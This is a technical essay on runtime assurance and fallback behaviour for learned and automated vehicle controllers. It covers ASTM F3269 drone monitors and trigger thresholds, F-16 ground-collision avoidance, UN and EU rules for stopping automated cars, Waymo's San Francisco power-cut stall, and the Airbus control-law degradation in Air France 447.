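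The drone's coverage excludes the top 20 metres, where no monitor works, and the band from 30 to 40 metres, where no recovery function works. ASTM allows coverage to consist of separate pieces but requires the system to operate only within them, so the drone couldn't climb from the lower piece to the upper one. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop new monitors or recovery functions for such gaps or disallow operation there. A camera that could guide a landing from 40 metres would close the gap between 30 and 40 metres.

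The formula doesn't require the monitor and the recovery function at a point to suit each other. A monitor that detects only navigation errors doesn't help if the danger is a stall. Nagarajan and colleagues ask for a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function. The formula also leaves out time. At 41 metres the drone is within the parachute's range, but if it is descending at 5 m/s and the parachute takes half a second to deploy, the drone will be at 38.5 metres when the parachute opens.

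### From delays to a trigger threshold

In the 2017 edition, ASTM divided the time needed for a recovery into four parts. The input delay is the time the sensors and the input manager take to supply the data, and the decision delay is the time the monitor and the switch take to act on them. The recovery delay then lasts until the recovery function starts to manoeuvre the aircraft. The vehicle response lasts from that point until the recovery has taken effect and the aircraft will no longer violate its limits. The trigger threshold has to leave enough time for all four, and the designer may add a safety buffer.

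In an example with invented figures, the delivery aircraft is descending at 10 m/s when it crosses the threshold. In the worst case, the network increases the descent rate by 2 m/s every second until the recovery function takes effect. The aircraft then pulls up at 4 m/s².

| Part of the recovery | Duration | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay | 0.15 s | 1.52 m |
| Decision delay | 0.10 s | 1.04 m |
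| Recovery delay | 0.25 s | 2.69 m |
| Vehicle response | 2.75 s | 15.13 m |
| Total | 3.25 s | 20.38 m |

The aircraft is descending at 11 m/s when the pull-up begins, and it loses another 11²/(2 × 4), or about 15 metres. With a buffer of 5 metres, the threshold is 30 + 20.4 + 5, or about 55.4 metres.

Small delays matter because the aircraft keeps sinking and picks up speed during them. If the monitor needed an extra half second, the threshold would have to be 64 metres. The threshold also depends on the rate of descent. At 5 m/s, about 42 metres would be enough, so a fixed threshold of 55.4 metres would interrupt many safe, gentle descents. The 2021 edition permits thresholds that change during flight, although ASTM cautions that these may be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

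The 2021 edition no longer defines the delays individually. It requires the designer to quantify all timing effects from sensor input to the end of recovery, including the time needed to select and initialise a recovery function and, where possible, to return to the nominal region.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The first worked example in the 2021 edition is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force already uses. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. ASTM treats the pilot as the complex function, since a pilot's licence doesn't account for every way a person can fail. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is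 heading clear of nearby terrain.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, explains that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position, predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a margin, so the system starts a recovery only at the last instant.

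Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. The recovery takes one second to begin and then pulls the aircraft up with an acceleration of about 39 m/s² (four times gravity). The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of 200²/39, or roughly 1,020 metres, and loses another 137 metres before it is level. Over flat ground, the autopilot would have to take over at about 240 metres plus a margin. During the recovery, the aircraft also travels nearly 700 metres forward. If a ridge 100 metres high lies at the end of that distance, the autopilot has to take over 100 metres higher. A simple height alarm would not account for the ridge, because it measures height only above the ground directly below.

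The developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not create a new danger, such as by manoeuvring abruptly in the wrong place. It also must not interrupt low flying that the pilot has under control, so it waits until the last instant to act. Preventing collisions ranks third, even though it is the system's purpose, because combat pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and can override the system. If they came to distrust it, it would save few of them.

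Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Air Force Reserve Command describes how the system flew the avoidance manoeuvre for a pilot from an Arizona training squadron. By May 2020, it had saved ten pilots and nine aircraft, according to a count from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced by Defence Blog. That count is now more than six years old. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system this year, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), but the article gives no new total.

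The saves are good evidence that an automatic recovery can work outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence for putting the same protection around a neural network. If the 1,670 test recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would be acceptable for a trained pilot who rarely needs rescuing. But a network that needed rescuing on one flight in a hundred could then crash about once in 56,000 flights, which is far too often for an airliner. This supports ASTM's advice in the 2021 edition not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. The 2017 edition already treated repeated recoveries on a single mission as a possible sign that the complex function wasn't working properly.

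### When the alarm concerns the model

So far, the complex function has misbehaved while the aircraft and its surroundings matched the designers' model. Suppose instead that ice on the delivery aircraft's wings limits its pull-up to 2.5 m/s², when the model predicts 4 m/s². The monitor triggers at 55.4 metres, the switch works, and the recovery function commands the correct manoeuvre, but the aircraft still sinks to about 26 metres, four metres below its limit. The 5-metre buffer is enough only if the aircraft can pull up at just over 3 m/s² or more.

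Engineers computed the coverage before the flight, for wings without ice. With ice, the recovery function works at fewer points, and the aircraft may already be outside the true coverage. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 excludes operation outside the coverage from its scope. It requires the designer to keep the system within the computed coverage, but it includes no procedure for detecting in flight that the computation was wrong, and therefore none for responding to an invalidation alarm.

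A designer could still use parts of the architecture for this purpose. The input manager's consistency check already compares measurements with a model of behaviour, so it could detect that the aircraft responds too weakly to its controls. But because the check is designed to validate data, the input manager might flag the accelerometer as faulty and discard the readings that reveal the ice.

A separate monitor for the pull-up assumption would be better. The standard lets monitors observe the whole aircraft's behaviour, and thresholds may change in flight. After an alarm, the monitor could recalculate the threshold for a pull-up of 2.5 m/s², which gives about 64.5 metres. This helps only if the alarm comes early enough, for instance because the aircraft responded weakly to gentle manoeuvres higher up. The monitor must also estimate how hard the aircraft can still pull up, which can't be determined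 from the alarm alone.

The monitor may also switch from one recovery function to another, so the designer could add one with weaker assumptions. The 2021 edition recommends that a recovery function signal the monitor when it can't provide an output. That doesn't help here, because the function does provide an output, but the wing can't deliver the expected lift.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe two designs with a last resort of this kind. In one, a pilot can disconnect a learning autopilot or take the controls if the automatic recovery isn't enough. The other, a cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center, ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over people. Ending a flight over empty land requires fewer assumptions about the wings than continuing it, but this is an option only for aircraft with nobody on board.

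In January 2025, ASTM started drafting a guide to address part of this gap. In the draft, ASTM (2025) states that existing standards don't sufficiently address certain failures that arise when systems are integrated, and that none offers approaches for monitoring these failures, assessing their effect on the flight and mitigating them in the air. The guide could cover some model errors, though its title and scope are still provisional.

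### How regulators treat it

F3269 is a voluntary standard, and an aviation authority still has to accept it as evidence. In the 2017 edition, ASTM expected it to become one of several acceptable means of compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far treated runtime assurance of machine learning largely as a research topic. In a presentation about the agency's plans for AI, FAA staff list it under supporting research and recommend an incremental approach that uses existing regulation as far as possible (FAA, 2024).

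Two US research reports support the same conclusion. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work done between 2021 and 2024, assesses runtime assurance among other ways to reduce risk, but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines a learned system at design assurance level A, the most demanding, and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

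The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more emphasis on evidence about the learned function itself. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. Stefani (2026) explains that under current EASA guidance, an applicant must show that the operational design domain is complete, which means verifying the system across all relevant conditions it might encounter. F3269 lets the learned function remain unverified, but designers need similar evidence for the monitors and recovery functions. Under either approach, designers must define the relevant conditions before the flight, and they could leave out the ice.

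In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers how they will detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This comes closer to an invalidation alarm, but the paper doesn't mention runtime assurance by name or specify what an aircraft should do in the seconds after either problem is detected.

That question is harder to answer when the aircraft has no pilot on board. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Designers of such aircraft can't rely on a pilot in the cockpit as the last recovery function, so they need an automatic one that works even when the model behind the other recovery functions is wrong.

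## Bringing an automated car to a safe stop

A car can stop within seconds, so regulators have based its fallback on stopping. But a car stopped in a motorway lane can still cause a crash. To reach a safer place, it has to keep driving with the same sensors, brakes and world model that may have caused the alarm.

### Who performs the fallback

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which contains the EU's technical rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the main terms. The operational design domain is the set of conditions an automated driving system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". This definition doesn't specify how large the reduction in risk must be.

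Leaving the domain is different from an invalidation alarm. The manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, and the system has to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light, road markings and the type of road. Suppose the domain includes wet roads, and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the world model predicts at least 6 m/s². The model is wrong although the car is inside its domain, so a car that checks only domain conditions would miss the error. Conversely, fog may take the car out of its domain while its model of the brakes remains accurate.

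SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. According to a legal text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving. At level 3, the system drives, but a person has to be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system brings the car to a safe state itself if it can't continue, so the vehicle may have no driver. The difference is smaller in practice, because a level 3 driver may be asleep or too slow, so UN rules require the car to stop by itself if nobody responds.

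### From detection to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. Under the amendments that took effect in January 2023, a fallback proceeds as follows.

1. **Detection.** The system checks itself continuously for failures and looks out for situations it can't handle. Some are known in advance, such as the end of the motorway. Others, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, are not.
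2. **Takeover request.** After a failure or an unexpected event, the system requests a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. Before a known event, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. The warning has to become stronger within 4 seconds and include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving.
3. **Start of the manoeuvre.** If the driver hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure it may start immediately.
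4. **Choice of a stopping place.** The system has to choose the place that minimises risk as far as circumstances allow, such as an emergency lane, the hard shoulder or the car's own lane. Only a system that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may drive faster than 60 km/h.
5. **Braking.** The system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure, or very briefly to alert the driver.
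6. **Signalling.** The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. During a lane change, the indicators replace them.
7. **Holding.** At standstill the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until after the next engine start.

At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 metres in the 10 seconds after it requests a takeover and another 50 while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops 250 metres and 15 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, it needs about 524 metres and 19 seconds. A car approaching the end of its permitted motorway at that speed must therefore request a takeover more than half a kilometre in advance.

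An unexpected event may not leave that much room. A car travelling at 20 m/s that detects fog 100 metres ahead enters it after 5 seconds and drives in it for the remaining 5 seconds of the wait. The car may slow down during this time, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. However, if it can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre at once, with full braking if necessary.

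The 10-second wait is reasonable if the problem lies ahead, or if one of several sensors has failed and the others suffice. It is harder to justify after an invalidation alarm, because the car keeps driving with a model that its monitor has just found to be wrong. The exception for severe failures may not help, because the UN defines these as failures of the vehicle or the driving system, such as a loss of braking or of an electronic control unit. A false assumption about the road's grip isn't a failed part. The UN lists bad weather as an example of an unexpected event, so a slippery road would probably lead to a takeover request and the usual wait.

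Slowing down during the wait, as Cofer's taxiing aircraft can, would reduce the danger considerably. On the wet road, halving the speed to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 50 metres to 12.5.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most drivers take over in well under 10 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

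Urgency explains part of this range. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car that complied with Regulation 157 and was travelling at 20 m/s would have stopped after 15 seconds, so a driver who took 25 seconds would not lose control of it. But the car might have stopped in a traffic lane, even though the driver was awake and about to respond.

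A fast takeover can be more dangerous than a slow one if the driver isn't yet able to drive well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation ended. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds. Takeover time measures when the driver resumes control, so the quality of the driving has to be measured separately. Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where a mistake injures no one, so the times may be different on a real road.

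Under UN Regulation 157, a driver who takes the wheel in response to a takeover request gains control only if the system also detects that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or mirrors. The system must also check throughout the journey that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movement. The regulation allows up to 30 seconds for the availability checks, then up to 15 seconds of warning before the takeover request. If a manufacturer used all of this time and started the stopping manoeuvre 10 seconds after the request, a car whose driver fell asleep at 130 km/h would travel about 2 kilometres before beginning to stop. This delay is acceptable while the automation works, but if the system's model of the world is wrong during that time, the car has neither a reliable system nor an alert driver.

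### Vehicles with nobody to take over

The EU rules of 2022 cover vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. These vehicles issue no takeover request, because nobody is supervising. When one reaches the boundary of its domain, or a failure prevents it from driving, it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The rules set the same deceleration target as the UN, at most 4 m/s², and require a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. The vehicle must signal its intention to passengers and other road users, and passengers must be able to request a stop.

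If a failure affects the brakes or the steering, the system has to account for how much braking or steering ability remains. On the wet road, it needs an estimate of how well the car can still brake, which the alarm doesn't supply.

A remote operator may assist the vehicle but may not drive it. The operator can request a minimal-risk manoeuvre, or confirm one that the stationary vehicle proposes. After a stop, the operator can also ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This makes stopping early less of a problem, because the vehicle can move to the roadside afterwards. At 6 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² would stop it again within about 35 centimetres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond.

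*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026. It left both definitions unchanged and added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives through a car park and parks itself. Manufacturers could previously register at most 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type per year, but the European Commission intends to allow cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed stops in less than 9 metres.

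The amendment also prevents one kind of needless stop. If a brief error in its position estimate makes a car appear to leave its domain, and the system then confirms that the car is still inside, the car does not need to enter a minimal-risk condition and may continue immediately. A car in a car park has time to check its position again before it reacts, but at motorway speed the same check would use up distance that the car might need for stopping. After recognised damage or misuse, even a parking car must go directly to the minimal-risk condition.

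### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the vehicle rules forum hosted by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two texts. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and serves countries with other certification regimes, such as the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

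Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect on the date of its formal adoption, which can't be before the end of January 2027.

The new texts contain fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157. In the session reports attached to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explains that they rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Some fixed numbers remain, such as the deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback, specified in a late amendment to the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

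The state at the end of the fallback is now called a "mitigated risk condition". The new term seems more accurate, since stopping a car in a motorway lane reduces some risks without minimising them. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulations specify when a vehicle has to reach this condition but not how it should get there or where it should stop. Under the draft guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The guidance gives four examples: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

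The experts haven't settled how much the choice should depend on whether a person is present. The new rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that don't (ADSF-2). In April, a draft of the guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could be held to a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) rejects this and proposes that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the domain. Four days later, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) recommended omitting an explanation of the fallback because the experts had not fully explored the differences between the two kinds.

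Several countries have since proposed changes, which are summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle regulations. In September 2026, Canada suggested that the system be required to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. The United Kingdom listed open questions about the definition, the assessment of risk and a vehicle's obligations after it has stopped. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that an ADSF-1 feature stop the car itself if there is too little time to hand over safely. They also proposed that the system gradually reduce its control as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the car begins to respond unsafely. This would help with the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues observed, provided the system's model is still good enough to judge what is unsafe.

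These proposals concern later work. The existing draft guidance goes to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to the session reports accompanying UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will take effect before the guidance on interpreting it is adopted.

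### How much each stopping place requires the car to know

The four examples in the draft guidance form a rough scale from worse to better stopping places. Reaching a better one usually requires more driving, and more of the world model has to be correct.

| Stopping place | What the system has to know | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Where the lane runs and roughly how well the brakes work | Traffic from behind |
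| On the shoulder | Also where the shoulder is, whether it is free, and what is approaching | Traffic passing close by |
| Off the highway | Also the route, the exit ramp and the junction beyond it | A longer drive with a doubtful model |
| In a parking space | Also where a free space is and how to manoeuvre among pedestrians | The longest drive, but little danger once parked |

Even a stop in the lane requires some perception. A car that went straight on a bend with a 500-metre radius would drift 2.5 metres sideways during the 50 metres it needs to stop from 20 m/s. A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Braking harder, at 8 m/s², would reduce the drift to about 60 centimetres and keep the car in its lane, but drivers behind would have less time to react. The car therefore has to see the lane, remember its shape from a moment ago,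 or brake harder than the rules normally provide for.

Stopping in the lane also leaves the car exposed to the conditions that may have caused the fallback. Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 metres and another driver approaches from behind at 20 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this driver needs about 63 metres to stop and hits the stationary car. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the driver needs 80 metres. Hazard lights help only if the driver can see them from far enough away.

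To reach the shoulder, the car has to cross a lane marking, which requires information about traffic approaching from behind. Under UN Regulation 157, the system should avoid forcing a vehicle behind it to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the sensors detect nothing, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range. In an ordinary lane, the assumed vehicle travels 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a hard shoulder, it travels at 80 km/h or 40 km/h faster than the car, whichever is slower.

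Suppose the car has slowed to 60 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h. The imaginary driver behind it starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the car begins to change lanes and has to stay at least half a second's travel behind it. The car then needs sensors that reach about 124 metres to the rear to move into a lane for slower traffic, but only about 15 metres to move onto the shoulder. The shoulder requires a much shorter range only because vehicles on it are assumed to be slower, which could be wrong if an ambulance is using it to pass a traffic jam. The same rules normally require the system to wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it changes lanes, which gives other drivers time to notice the hazard lights.

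Leaving the highway takes longer still. If the next exit is 2 kilometres away, a car travelling at 20 m/s reaches it in 100 seconds. If the car stops in its lane instead and help takes 20 minutes to arrive, it stands there for 1,200 seconds. On these figures, driving on is safer unless each second of driving with the doubtful model is more than twelve times as dangerous as a second of standing in the lane. If the only problem is that the car brakes slightly less well than predicted, driving slowly to the exit is probably better. If the system can no longer tell where other vehicles are, it should stop much sooner.

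Because the alarm doesn't usually show which of these has happened, a cautious system could aim for the shoulder but keep a plan for stopping in its lane ready, like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. If perception worsened on the way, the car would stop where it was. This helps only if the system notices that perception has worsened. Continuing to a supposedly better place can also cause serious harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

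### Stops in unsafe places

Regulators could learn from experience which stopping places are dangerous, but only if manufacturers report them. The 2026 rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition that was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the rules don't require a report if the vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. They also don't require one if the vehicle comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

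The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose that in 1,000 fallbacks, two vehicles fail to stop and 40 stop just beyond a blind bend. Under this rule, the manufacturer would report only the two failures, and the fallback would appear to work 99.8 per cent of the time. Other reporting rules might apply if a vehicle hit one of the stationary cars, but the stops beyond the bend that ended without a collision would go unreported, even though a manufacturer could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

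SAE's reading prevailed in July 2026, at least for the first version of the guidance. The experts removed the provisions about the chosen stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They added a provision for vehicles that don't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A manufacturer that commits to stopping on the shoulder might therefore have to report a stop in the lane, while one that describes such a stop as acceptable might not. The experts agreed to revisit situations in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved away.

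Regulators could ask manufacturers for facts about these stops, such as where the vehicle stopped, for how long, and how fast the traffic around it was moving. If they asked for a judgement instead, without defining an unsafe place, manufacturers would report different things and regulators couldn't compare the results. That is a reasonable argument for leaving these stops out for now, but asking for facts would avoid most of the problem.

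### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some stayed there long enough to block other vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said in a statement a few days later that it had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But sometimes a car also sent Waymo's staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind,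 and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

An example with invented figures shows how such a backlog develops. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and ten people answer requests, each of which takes half a minute, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If each moving car normally sends one request every two hours, about 7 arrive per minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each moving car might send one every half hour. About 27 requests then arrive per minute at first. After a quarter of an hour, nearly 80 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits about four minutes. The number of waiting cars levels off at about 200, a quarter of the fleet, but only because waiting cars send no new requests.

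Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, since a short stop at a junction does little harm and a person may notice something the software has missed. It works if requests from different cars are mostly independent. The power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, so the staff were busiest when the cars most needed help. The stopped cars also obstructed buses, emergency vehicles and each other, doing more harm together than a single car would have done. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed these problems.

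Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could pass dark signals more decisively. It also announced that it would adapt the confirmation checks to the size of its fleet and improve its emergency planning. The software change should reduce requests in the next power cut. It would help less if something else confused the whole fleet at once, such as a failure of the mobile network, which might also prevent the cars from contacting staff.

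A car that asks for remote help needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. Depending on how much it can still perceive, it could proceed slowly as at a four-way stop, or move to the side of the road after a set time. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the UN's experts might develop requirements for how an automated vehicle should perform when it doesn't receive the remote support it expects. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is also considering a chapter on remote assistance for its voluntary guidance and is collecting comments until July 2027.

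## Airbus flight-control laws and the loss of Air France 447

An airliner can't stop in flight when something fails, so a person or a computer has to keep flying it. Airbus therefore designed the controls of its modern airliners to degrade in steps. After certain failures, the computers switch to a simpler control law that needs less data and leaves more of the work to the pilots. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, made this switch over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, when ice disrupted its airspeed measurements. The computers rejected the false readings, as their designers intended, but the pilots who took over lost control within about a minute, and all 228 people on board died.

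### From normal law to mechanical backup

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers that calculate how far to move each control surface. A control law is the rule for this calculation. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the A330's laws in its 2012 final report on the accident.

Under normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. This ratio is 1 in level flight, so if the pilot leaves the stick alone, the computers hold the aircraft roughly level. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers also enforce limits, called protections, on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). If the angle of attack grows too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, lift drops and the aircraft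 stalls. The A330's protections prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, provided the sensors are working.

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Protections that remain | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands load factor | Commands rate of roll | All | None |
| Alternate 1 | Commands load factor | Commands rate of roll | Load factor, sometimes weaker speed protections | Certain faults in the control surfaces |
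| Alternate 2 | Commands load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Load factor, sometimes weaker speed protections | Contradictory airspeeds |
| Direct | Moves the elevators directly | Moves the roll surfaces directly | None | Loss of all three primary computers |
| Mechanical backup | No effect | No effect | None | Loss of all five flight-control computers |

Each step down reduces the information the computers need. To limit the angle of attack, they need reliable air data. To hold a load factor, they need measurements of the aircraft's motion from inertial sensors, which work without air data. Direct law needs little more than the position of the stick. The mechanical backup needs no computer, because the pilots control pitch with a wheel that tilts the tailplane and steer with the rudder pedals. Airbus intended the backup only to keep the aircraft under control while the crew restores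 the computers.

The pilots therefore have more to do. Under alternate 2, if a gust tips the aircraft to one side, it stays tipped until the pilot corrects it. Under direct law, the pilot also has to adjust the tailplane by hand whenever the speed changes.

Flight 447 ended under alternate 2B, a variant that applies when the computers have rejected all three sources of air data. Some coefficients in the pitch rule normally vary with airspeed, but under 2B they are fixed at values suited to 330 knots, the maximum speed with the flaps retracted. Control surfaces act more strongly at high speed, so values chosen for the maximum should prevent the computers from moving them too far. This fallback relies on weaker assumptions because it doesn't need a measured speed. The BEA found that 2B hardly changes the handling, although the aircraft can respond unusually when it flies abnormally slowly.

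### How the computers judge airspeed

A pitot probe is a small tube that faces the oncoming air and measures its total pressure. Other sensors measure the static pressure of the surrounding air, and computers calculate the airspeed from the two. The A330 has three independent systems of this kind. Each probe has a heater, but in some high clouds ice crystals enter the probe faster than the heater can melt them. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the indicated airspeed drops sharply. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

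The flight-control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. For example, if the readings are 275, 274 and 150 knots, they reject the 150 and use 274.5. If the 274 reading then falls to 110, the computers can't determine which of the two remaining speeds is right, so they reject both and change to alternate 2.

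Comparing the probes' readings alone would not detect three probes icing up together, since readings of 92, 90 and 91 knots agree closely. The computers therefore also change to alternate 2 if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. A real deceleration that large would exceed 1.5 times gravity, which an airliner can't produce in cruise. The check is in effect an invalidation alarm, because it detects a reading that the model of the aircraft's motion rules out. But if all three readings fell together by 5 knots a second, they would pass both tests.

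A false airspeed also affects other instruments. In an example from the BEA, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 (eight-tenths of the speed of sound) into a 30-knot headwind when ice reduces the measured Mach number to 0.3. The true airspeed is 461 knots, but the computers calculate 182 knots. The inertial sensors still measure a ground speed of 431 knots, so the computers calculate a tailwind of 249 knots. The displayed altitude also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers correct altitude for Mach number. A pilot may respond by pulling the nose up, even though the aircraft has not descended.

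Rejecting such data is better than acting on it. In 1996 a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 caused the captain's airspeed indicator to show a false reading of 350 knots. To correct the apparent excess speed, the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced thrust. The aircraft slowed, and the crew failed to recover before it hit the sea.

### Flight 447 after the autopilot disconnected

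The captain left the cockpit for a rest shortly after 2:00 (UTC), leaving two copilots, aged 37 and 32. The younger was flying. According to the BEA, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the autothrust, which controls the engines automatically. The flight-control computers detected the sudden drop in speed and changed to alternate 2B law, which stayed active until the end of the flight.

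The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The younger copilot took the controls and corrected the roll by moving the stick almost from stop to stop. He also pulled back, and within about ten seconds the nose rose from 2.5 degrees above the horizon, its position in level cruise, to 11 degrees. The other copilot announced that they had lost the airspeed readings and started reading out messages. He then noticed that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The younger copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

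A climb this steep slows the aircraft. At Mach 0.8 it was moving through the air at about 237 m/s. If thrust had matched drag, climbing 3,000 feet (914 metres) would have reduced this to √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914), or about 196 m/s. The aircraft lost more speed than this because its engines were producing less thrust than level flight required. Just before the failure, the autothrust had reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly. When the autothrust disconnected, a function called thrust lock held the engines at this temporary setting, and the pilot didn't release it for 13 seconds. Holding the last command is a common fallback, but it works badly if that command was only meant as a brief correction.

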